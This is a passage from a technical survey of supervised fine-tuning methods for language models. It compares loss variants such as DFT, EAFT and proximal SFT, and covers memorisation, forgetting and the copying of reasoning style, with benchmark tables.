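Proximal SFT scored about one point lower than ordinary SFT in mathematics and clearly higher outside it. But IFEval, which tests instruction following, accounts for all of the drop in ordinary SFT's out-of-domain average. On the other six tests, ordinary SFT raised the average from 57.5% to 58.5% for Qwen and from 48.5% to 53.3% for Llama, while proximal SFT raised it to 59.3% and 57.5%. In this experiment, ordinary SFT on long solutions transferred fairly well to other subjects but damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

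That damage was hard to undo. When Zhu and colleagues began with ordinary SFT and then switched to Proximal SFT, mathematics performance improved slightly, but IFEval fell to 55.07% for Qwen and 33.08% for Llama. Later RL on mathematics didn't restore the IFEval score. After RL, the Qwen model trained with ordinary SFT scored 53.89%, while the one trained with Proximal SFT scored 73.73%. Adding a KL penalty to the SFT loss did not prevent the drop.

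How much the model can learn depends on how often the copy is refreshed. When Zhu and colleagues never refreshed it, Qwen's IFEval score rose to 76.46%, but its AIME24 score reached only 13.02%, compared with 22.08% for SFT.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Probability alone leaves out something important. A token can be unlikely because the model has no strong expectation, or because the model is confident that a different token should come next. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second situation a confident conflict and argue that it causes most of the forgetting in SFT. Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

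$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \tilde H_t\,\log\pi_t,\qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{-\sum_{v\in\text{top }20}P_t(v)\log P_t(v)}{\ln 20}$$

$P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum covers the 20 most likely tokens. The weight ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1, when all 20 are equally likely.

Suppose the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.01. If it gives 0.98 to one other token and 0.01 to a third, the EAFT weight is about 0.04. If it spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over 19 other tokens, the EAFT weight is about 0.99. DFT gives the reference token a weight of 0.01 in both cases.

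Measured over all the logits, the gradient in a confident conflict is only about 1.4 times as large as when the model spreads its probability over many weak candidates, although Diao and colleagues describe it as very large. The two gradients differ more clearly in direction. In a confident conflict, nearly all of the downward push falls on the one token the model was sure of. If that token reflects something the model uses in many other contexts, pushing it down could do more damage than taking a little probability from many weak candidates.

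In a pilot experiment, researchers left out tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks. They then trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematical solutions by a much larger Qwen model. They measured general ability as the average score on a broad knowledge test (MMLU), an instruction-following test (IFEval) and a Chinese test of working out what pronouns refer to.

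| Model and test | Base model | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

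EAFT reduced the loss of general ability by between a third and four-fifths compared with SFT, and scored within about one point of it in mathematics. It also reduced forgetting after training on medical questions (a loss of 1.6 points instead of 4.8) and on software tool use (3.6 instead of 6.3). These tests measure forgetting rather than transfer.

DFT did much worse here than in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. It trailed SFT in mathematics on all three models and caused more forgetting than SFT on two of them. These models were already instruction-tuned, while Wu and colleagues mostly started from low-scoring base models. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) likewise reports that changing the loss is not enough for instruction-tuned models whose own outputs differ greatly from the training data.

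DFT can also amplify its own changes, because a token whose probability rises gets more weight in the next update. According to *PriFT* (2026), this makes DFT drift further from the original model than SFT does, and Shenfeld and colleagues link such drift to forgetting. *PriFT* instead computes the token weights from a frozen copy of the original model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that DFT drifts and becomes unstable, although its mathematical analysis places DFT closer to the RL objective than SFT is.

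Researchers still disagree about how to treat confident conflicts. When Diao and colleagues left out the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.6% in mathematics, lower than before training, so some of those tokens must carry useful information. Yu and colleagues' method, RankTuner, gives extra weight to targets with low probability and low entropy, which EAFT suppresses.

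### The cost for new knowledge

A fact that the model doesn't know often appears in the training data as an unlikely token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.001, SFT pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.999 and DFT with a strength of about 0.001. Wu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

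EAFT has a similar weakness when the model is confidently wrong. Diao and colleagues advise against using it to correct outdated facts, because it would treat the correction as a conflict and suppress it. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) found that errors the base model holds with high confidence tend to resist correction even with ordinary SFT. However, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that training on unknown facts can make a model forget facts it knew well, so a loss that limits the learning of new facts may also protect old ones.

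Li and colleagues examined when the benefit outweighs the cost. They used a family of losses that includes both SFT and the equivalent of DFT:

$$f_\alpha(\pi)=\frac{1-\pi^\alpha}{\alpha},\qquad \text{push on the reference token's logit}=\pi^\alpha(1-\pi)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss. At $\alpha=1$ it gives the same gradient as DFT, and larger values discount unlikely tokens even more. A model's knowledge of a subject before fine-tuning was estimated from the average probability it gave to the tokens in the training solutions. The table shows one model for each of the three main tasks. In the puzzles, the model had to read text drawn with keyboard characters.

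| Task and model | Average probability before training | Base model | SFT loss | DFT-style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The DFT-style loss gave clearly better results than the SFT loss in mathematics and about the same results in medicine, but models trained with it learned nothing useful from the puzzles. It also did worse than the SFT loss when Li and colleagues trained models on instructions in seven languages with little text online, including Wolof and Yoruba. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 7.1% to 16.1% with the SFT loss, but only to 11.5% with the DFT-style loss. Developers can measure the average probability before training, so it is a practical guide to choosing a loss.

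Other differences between the experiments may have exaggerated the pattern. Li and colleagues sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1.0 but used temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles. A model that puts more probability on its top choices has less of an advantage at temperature 0. They also compared models of different sizes after general instruction training. The DFT-style model won 42% of head-to-head comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. But the learning rate and batch size also changed with the model, so size may not explain the whole trend.

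Li and colleagues tested the effect of label quality on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, keeping the model and questions the same. Qwen2.5-14B scored 82% before training. Training on the original labels raised this to 95.0% with the SFT loss and 93.4% with the DFT-style loss. After a small number of wrong labels were added to the training data, accuracy was 27.0% with the SFT loss, close to guessing, and 91.6% with the DFT-style loss. Discounting unlikely answers, as the DFT-style loss does, therefore lowered accuracy slightly with the original labels but prevented most of the damage from the wrong ones.

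*InfoSFT* (2026) proposes a compromise that gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability. It reports better generalisation in mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, and a better balance between learning and forgetting. This rule would still give little weight to a fact to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

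## Memorising solutions and prompts instead of methods

All the losses in the previous section train a model to reproduce the reference solution, and a model can get better at that in two ways. It can learn the method, which makes the right steps likely on any similar problem. It can also link something distinctive in the prompt, such as a name or a set of numbers, to the text that followed it in training. Both lower the training loss, but only learning the method helps on a new problem. Similarly, if every training prompt gives the same instruction, the model can fit the data without using that instruction.

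### Telling stored text from a method

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and many valid solutions. A model that reaches the right answer by a different route from the reference solution has probably learned something more general than that solution's text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues based a measure on this idea in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Several runs reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems but differed widely on test problems, so final training accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy.

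Kang and colleagues looked instead at how well the model solved each training problem before it had memorised the solution. They measured memorisation by perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL per token. "Observe 12 + 5 = 17", the example from the first section, has an NLL of about 5.3 over six tokens, so its perplexity is about 2.4. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token. A solution counts as memorised when its perplexity is no higher than a threshold $p$. If $\mathrm{Acc}_m$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct after $m$ passes through the data (epochs), and $\mathrm{Perp}_m$ is the perplexity of the reference solution at that point, then

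$$\mathrm{MaskedAcc}_m=\mathrm{Acc}_m\cdot\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Perp}_m>p]$$

$$\mathrm{PreMemAcc}_m=\min\left(\max_{m'\le m}\mathrm{MaskedAcc}_{m'},\;\mathrm{Acc}_m\right)$$

Pre-memorisation accuracy is therefore the best accuracy the model reached on a problem while the reference solution was still unmemorised. The minimum lowers the figure if the model has since become worse at the problem. Here is an invented example with two problems and a threshold of 1.5:

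| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of both reference solutions | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy on problem A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on problem B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

After the third epoch, the model solves both problems every time. But its pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.7 on A and 0.1 on B, because it rarely solved B before it memorised the solution. The average, 0.4, is the estimate of test accuracy.

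This estimate was close across runs with different learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes. For Llama, $R^2$ (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH. For Gemma, it was 0.97 on GSM8K and 0.88 on MATH. Kang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds $p$ and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy, which accounts for part of the fit, but a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked well on other runs with the same model and dataset. The test problems resembled the training problems, so the measure predicts in-domain performance and gives little direct information about performance under changed rules or on other subjects.

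A second experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closer to those cases. They began the model's answer to a training problem with a neutral phrase, "First" or "We know that", that the reference solution did not start with. A model that can solve the problem should be able to continue from there. Accuracy was almost perfect without the phrase and fell considerably with it, mostly on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. Adding new problems similar to these gave the same test accuracy with about half to two-thirds as much data as adding problems at random.

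### Many passes over the same solutions

Memorisation can continue after test accuracy has stopped improving. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term over-memorisation for when a model's test accuracy is still good but the perplexity of the test problems' reference solutions has become high. The model now assigns very high probability to one way of writing a solution and very low probability to other valid ways. Its accuracy doesn't suffer as long as the preferred way works.

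Ruan and colleagues mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic mathematics problems. Lowering the learning rate delayed over-memorisation but did not prevent it. At a learning rate of 0.00002, test perplexity eventually rose to 16 over a 20-epoch run, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed above 70%. The same pattern appeared with other models and in programming, where ten epochs of training raised test perplexity from 1.66 to 4.08 and accuracy from 37.8% to 50.6%.

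To measure the harm, they compared the same run after three epochs and after ten. GSM8K accuracy was almost the same (75.6% and 76.4%), although test perplexity was more than four times as high after ten. Average accuracy on six out-of-domain benchmarks fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Nearly half of that fall came from a multiple-choice science and mathematics test, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among its four options would give 25%, so the model was probably giving answers in the wrong format. On the other five benchmarks, the average fell by only 1.2 points. The later checkpoint also lost more accuracy when the answer had to start with an unfamiliar phrase, and it was less likely to find a correct answer when given three or more attempts per problem.

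These declines are small, but the usual way of choosing a checkpoint tends to hide them. In one run, selecting by accuracy on held-out problems gave epoch 9, while selecting by perplexity gave epoch 2. Epoch 9 was 1.3 points better in-domain but 2.7 points worse out of domain. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate checkpoint within a limited range of perplexity. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 worked better than using either checkpoint alone, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% out of domain.

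They also tried multiplying each token's loss by $1-\pi$, so that tokens the model already predicts well count for less. After ten epochs, the out-of-domain average was 60.9% instead of 58.1%. DFT does roughly the opposite, since it discounts unlikely tokens, but the results don't necessarily conflict. After several epochs most of the training tokens are already likely, and the $1-\pi$ factor stops training from raising their probability much further.

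A much larger cost can appear when someone trains the model again. Recipes such as s1 and LIMO teach reasoning from a thousand worked solutions or fewer and go over them 5 and 15 times, and repeated passes over long CoT data can raise scores measured straight afterwards. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether the reasoning lasts. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of 221 competition problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems, so that any later difference had to come from how the solutions were presented. Three versions of the model each received 140 updates of 32 solutions:

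- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model visited the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a new correct solution almost every time.

Sheikh then trained each model further on non-mathematical data. The mildest version was one epoch of everyday instructions written by people, at the same learning rate as before. Two harsher versions used 20 updates at three times that rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on short puzzles with answers but no working. Sheikh also repeated the experiment with solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. In every test, Sheikh opened the reasoning section of the response for the model, so that no model was penalised merely for failing to start reasoning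 on its own.

| Model | Before further training | One epoch of instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled, own solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained, own solutions | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions, own | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Drilled, gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | not tested | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Once-trained, gpt-oss-120b | 96.3 | not tested | 94.6 | 94.8 |

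Before the further training, the drilled models' fragility did not show in their accuracy. The contrast was even larger on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems. Among the models trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions, the drilled one fell from 73.7% to 11.0% after the harsh instruction training, while the once-trained one went from 72.9% to 78.0%. With only 59 problems, the uncertainty is roughly 13 to 16 points, so the rise may be due to chance, but the fall is not. The loss of about nine points on MATH-500 after an ordinary epoch better indicates what a developer might see in practice.

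The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one and wasn't damaged, so the damage comes from repeating the same texts. It doesn't require word-for-word memorisation. The drilled model's most likely next token matched 90.7% of the tokens in its training solutions, up from 85.1% for the base model. Much of the change was that tokens already likely under the base model became even likelier. To test whether this was enough to cause the damage, Sheikh trained another model for one pass on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which contain more of the tokens the base model rates as likely. That model moved about three-quarters as far from the base model as the drilled one did, measured by KL divergence, but it wasn't fragile. Why repetition causes the damage is still unknown.

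The lost ability was easy to recover. Five updates on 160 new solutions raised the drilled model's score from 59.3% to 93.9%. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to ordinary chat prompts, with almost no mathematics, raised it to 94.0%. The later training had therefore suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. In a milder instruction stage, including two of the original solutions in each batch of 32 examples prevented nearly all of the loss.

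Across four sets of drilled problems, the drilled model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one in the harsh instruction stage. The 9B model was still robust after about three passes, but a 35B model and one from another family were fragile by then in one of the two harsh tests. All the training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so full fine-tuning may behave differently. On a skill the base model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a short response, repetition mainly made learning worse. The drilled model reached 37.9%, the fresh-solution model 58.1% and the once-trained model 66.3%.

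### Connections missing from the training paths

Even without repetition, a model may fit its training solutions perfectly without learning to combine what they contain. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a simplified setting where a plan is a path through a directed graph and each node is one token. Each training text gives a start, a target and then a valid path between them, and the model must find paths for start and target pairs it has not seen.

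Their analysis assumes that the model's prediction depends only on the target $t$ and the current node $u$. Let $N_{t,u,k}$ be the number of times the training paths go from $u$ to $k$ on the way to $t$. The SFT loss is then lowest when

$$P(k\mid t,u)=\frac{N_{t,u,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{t,u,k'}}$$

whenever the denominator is above zero. If the training paths never pass from $u$ towards $t$, the loss places no constraint on the prediction.

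An example graph has five nodes and the edges A→B, B→C, C→D, E→C and E→A. The training set contains three paths: A→B→C with target C, B→C→D with target D, and E→C→D with target D. The counts are as follows.

| Target | Current node | Next node in training | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 1 |
| C | B | C | 1 |
| D | B | C | 1 |
| D | E | C | 1 |
| D | C | D | 2 |
| D | A | none | 0 |

Suppose the model is then asked for a path from A to D. The answer is A→B→C→D, because the training data shows that A leads to B and that D can be reached from B. But no training path goes from A towards D, and the last row is empty, so a model with the lowest possible loss could put any node after A. SFT has taught the model which nodes occur together, but not transitivity, the rule that if A leads to B and B leads to D, then A leads to D.

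RL can fill the gap without being given the pair A and D. Suppose the model, asked to go from E to D, tries E→A→B→C→D. The path is valid, so it earns a reward, and training on it adds a count for going from A to B on the way to D. Wang and colleagues prove that in this setting basic RL without a KL penalty amounts to SFT on the model's own correct paths, so its advantage comes from the new paths the model finds.

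One experiment tested this by training a very small transformer on paths between about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes in a random 100-node graph. Further SFT on the same paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while RL raised it. With RL but no KL penalty, the model eventually produced only one path for each training pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall too.

The theorem assumes that the model is something like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair of target and current node. Real language models share parameters between entries, so what they learn about one pair can help with another. The theorem shows that the SFT loss doesn't require this transfer, but not how often it happens in large models anyway.

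### Instructions that never change

A prompt template can create the same kind of gap. In Chu and colleagues' GeneralPoints experiments, for example, face cards counted as 10 in every training prompt. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that this fixed prompt caused much of SFT's failure when the card values changed. A rule that is the same in every prompt doesn't help the model predict which solution comes next, so the model can ignore it and still reach a low loss.

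The experiments used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban training used a 6×6 grid with one box and the actions up, down, left and right. The test prompt renamed the actions, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 98% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92% with the original action names, but both scored 0% with the new ones. Early in training, both models still used the new names as instructed, but they stopped doing so as training continued.

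To check whether the models could still solve the puzzles, Lin and colleagues showed them the new action names but scored their replies by the old ones. Accuracy was 93% for Qwen and 90% for Llama, so the models had kept the skill and were ignoring the instruction. On GeneralPoints, the same test gave 68% for Llama, close to its normal 71%, but only 1% for Qwen. The explanation therefore doesn't cover every case.

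To fix this, they varied the rule during training. In Sokoban, each example used random words for the four actions and included their meanings. In GeneralPoints, they used several sets of values for the face cards, none above 10. They also tried CoT solutions, with and without the varied prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first by Qwen and then by Llama. For the RL models, they briefly ran SFT on CoT solutions before RL, because the original models rarely earned any reward.

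| Training | Sokoban, renamed actions | Sokoban, 10×10 grid, two boxes | GeneralPoints, face cards all 5 or all 7 | GeneralPoints, face cards 11, 12, 13 | GeneralPoints, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 24 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 88 / 88 | 9 / 12 | 71 / 68 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| CoT | 58 / 32 | 28 / 24 | 90 / 92 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
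| Varied prompts and CoT | 98 / 96 | 40 / 30 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 67 / 19 | 10 / 2 | 84 / 85 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

Varied prompts almost solved the problem of renamed actions, and they also worked for face cards worth 5 or 7. But they made no real difference when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the change that Chu and colleagues had tested, because the models had never had to calculate with numbers above 10. Training on chain-of-thought solutions solved this problem even when the prompt stayed the same. These solutions may help because the model has to state each card's value before calculating with it, which gives the rule in the prompt some influence on what the model writes.

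These results also make it unlikely that SFT failed mainly because the prompts printed by Chu and colleagues contain contradictory card values. Lin and colleagues used a template with consistent values, and SFT on answers alone still failed.

The comparison with RL is less clear than it looks in the table. The CoT solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same tasks, keeping only its correct answers. The best SFT results therefore depend on RL having already found good solutions, and they show that SFT can pass on what a model has learned through RL. The RL baseline was also weak on Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of the original puzzles, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. Still, the experiments show that a model trained with the ordinary SFT loss can perform well under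 changed rules, at least on these two tasks, when the training data makes the rules matter.

### Memorisation alongside reasoning

A model can memorise its training problems and still learn to solve them. The best evidence comes from Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann claims that Bob is a knave, and Bob claims that they are both knights. Then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead claims that exactly one of them is a knight, then Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. A model that repeated a memorised answer to the first puzzle would get the second wrong, although the same reasoning solves both.

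Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used small changes like this to measure memorisation:

$$\mathrm{LiMem}=\mathrm{Acc}\times(1-\mathrm{CR})$$

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR is the share of those it still solves after the change. The score is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but not after the change. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. The score reached about 50% on the training puzzles with eight people, strong evidence of memorisation.

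Accuracy on new puzzles rose at the same time. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally also improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people. GPT-4o-mini's results could not have come from recalling stored answers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of new puzzles with four or five people.

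A model's memorisation score can rise even while the model is generalising better. Suppose a model first solves 20% of the training puzzles and fails on 70% of those after they are changed. Its score is 0.14 (0.20 × 0.70), and it solves 6% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves all the training puzzles and fails on half of them after a change. Its score has risen to 0.50, but the share it solves in both forms has also risen, to 50%. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose memorisation score went up during training while its failure rate on changed versions of solved puzzles went down.

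Training on wrong answers gave further evidence that the models were learning more than a list of answers. Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong by changing at least one person's role, and Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles, perhaps because many of the remaining roles were correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer in its training set of five-person puzzles was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

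The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to nearly zero when a puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, even on puzzles from the training set. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate knights with honesty from ordinary language. Lin and colleagues' explanation for Sokoban would also fit, because knights always told the truth and knaves always lied in the training puzzles. Training on puzzles that vary the definition would help show which explanation is right.

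## Copying the style and shape of the reference

Besides memorising solutions to particular problems, a model can copy features that all its training solutions share, such as their length, layout, stock phrases and patterns of exploration. SFT weights all tokens equally, so it trains the model to reproduce these features as strongly as the steps that make a solution correct.

Features that the reference solutions share may be easier to learn than details specific to one problem. If 1,000 solutions open with "Observe", as in "Observe 12 + 5 = 17", then 1,000 examples raise that word's probability in almost the same context, while the result is specific to one problem. The model can learn length in a similar way. It stops writing when it produces an end-of-text token, and every reference solution ends with one, so short solutions teach it to stop early. A single structural token can also affect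 everything after it. For example, many reasoning models write their CoT between an opening and a closing marker, and a model that writes the closing marker immediately skips the reasoning.

### Students that reason like their training data

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures how closely a student model copies the habits in its training data. Before fine-tuning, the student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every response, about 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. It was then fine-tuned on 40,000 chemistry solutions by a stronger model, Kimi K3, and only 10.6% of those contained any backtracking. Afterwards, the student backtracked in 12.6% of its responses, about 0.27 times per 1,000 tokens, and later rounds of training on its own answers hardly changed this. The teacher had little reason to include dead ends, because it had seen the correct product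 of each reaction and was told to write a concise explanation under fixed headings. The student copied this style even though it has to work without the answer.

A strong teacher can pass on its style without its performance. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on answers to identical prompts from several teachers and tested them on CL-bench, which measures how well a model learns from material in the prompt. Kimi K3 scored highest among the teachers (27.0), but its student scored lowest among the students (19.7), while the best student scored 22.8. Each student's reasoning was about as long as its teacher's.

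Copied habits can also help. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a model trained on another model's solutions with one trained by RL directly from the base model. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the RL model almost never used, although both wrote similar amounts of mathematics. The paper links the distilled model's better performance to this more flexible way of reasoning.

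### Training that removes the reasoning

The loss of a habit is easiest to see when the reference solutions contain no reasoning section at all. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each reference solution gave a short explanation and a final answer, but had no separate reasoning section. Twist and colleagues define the valid-reasoning rate (VR) as the share of responses whose reasoning section is complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. They also measure accuracy among those responses alone, which they call Rpass@1. Overall accuracy is then

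$$\mathrm{pass@1}=\mathrm{VR}\cdot\mathrm{Rpass@1}+(1-\mathrm{VR})\cdot\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{invalid}}$$

where the last term is accuracy among responses without valid reasoning.

They compared five ways of preparing the same data. Two used ordinary SFT, one with an empty reasoning section before the answer and one without. Two others kept the empty section but excluded it from the loss, so the model learns what to write after an empty section without learning to produce one. One of these also excluded the prompt from the loss. For the fifth, they gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, each question and its answer and had it write a brief summary of the reasoning, which they added to the reference solution.

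The table shows accuracy and then the valid-reasoning rate, both in percent. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, is out of domain here.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 / 73.0 | 95.3 / 98.4 | 32.4 / 57.4 | 85.9 / 93.8 | 23.8 / 83.6 | 96.5 / 99.6 |
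| No reasoning section | 52.3 / 0.0 | 96.3 / 96.3 | 54.5 / 0.2 | 69.9 / 58.6 | 19.9 / 59.2 | 41.4 / 44.9 |
| Empty section | 54.1 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 60.2 | 43.2 / 70.9 | 70.1 / 100 | 22.9 / 61.5 | 74.8 / 79.7 |
| Empty section not in loss | 42.8 / 81.4 | 96.5 / 99.8 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 71.7 / 100 | 20.7 / 61.9 | 64.8 / 69.3 |
| Only the answer in loss | 45.1 / 83.0 | 96.5 / 99.6 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 77.5 / 99.0 | 31.8 / 71.3 | 49.8 / 52.5 |
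| Teacher's reasoning added | 50.8 / 99.2 | 96.7 / 99.6 | 55.3 / 98.2 | 68.4 / 100 | 10.9 / 23.6 | 21.1 / 21.9 |

With ordinary SFT, Qwen's accuracy in chemistry nearly doubled, but it stopped producing valid reasoning. Part of the gain came from completing more responses, since 27% of them broke off during the reasoning before training. The trained model could still explain its answers because the training data contained explanations. The fourth model, Nemotron-7B, also stopped producing valid reasoning in chemistry, but on GSM8K it kept its reasoning and most of its accuracy.

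For Qwen, the two kinds of ordinary SFT used identical answers, but training with an empty reasoning section lowered GSM8K accuracy to 79.5%, while omitting the section did no harm. By the formula, responses with valid reasoning contributed about 59 of the 79.5 points. Another 18.2% of responses broke off without a usable answer, so the other 20 points must have come from the 21.7% with an empty section. Nearly all of those responses were therefore correct. Most of the lost accuracy came from reasoning that the model started but never finished, and skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy very little on these fairly easy problems.

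Leaving the empty section out of the loss preserved much of the reasoning in Qwen and Nemotron, though Qwen then learned less chemistry. Adding the teacher's reasoning preserved even more in these two models and in Llama-R1. None of the methods worked well for Olmo, and adding the teacher's reasoning was the worst. After Olmo was trained this way, most of its GSM8K responses ended before the reasoning section closed, though they were well below the length limit.

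Llama-R1's accuracy on GSM8K fell by at least eight points with every method, including those that kept its valid-reasoning rate at 100%, so valid reasoning doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Each test used only 256 questions, so the chemistry scores are uncertain by about seven points either way.

### Two teachers with the same correct answers

Long reasoning can also cause problems if the student copies its unproductive parts. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematical problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained four base models on each teacher's set. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

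| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions were weaker than those trained on gpt-oss-120b's, even though DeepSeek-R1's solutions were easier to fit, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against about 0.6. Longer training did not close the gap in the two models tested, nor did raising the limit on response length in the three models that supported a higher one.

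To find out why, Li and colleagues had another model label the reasoning steps in 100 solutions from each teacher. DeepSeek-R1 used more than twice as many steps as gpt-oss-120b. It proposed a new idea in a third of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and often moved straight from one proposal to the next without working out the first. A Qwen3-8B student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was 12% more likely to skip between proposals in this way than a student trained on gpt-oss-120b's. The DeepSeek-R1 student also sometimes returned to ideas it had already tried and abandoned.

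They then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every training solution and trained the models again. Performance fell much more with gpt-oss-120b's solutions than with DeepSeek-R1's, where some scores rose. Many of DeepSeek-R1's steps therefore seem to have added little.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the solutions that branched most. For each DeepSeek-R1 solution, they calculated the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the half of the solutions with the lowest shares and, as a control, another on the half with the highest.

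| Training data for Qwen3-8B | AIME25 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Half with the least branching | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Half with the most branching | 52.3 | 56.2 |
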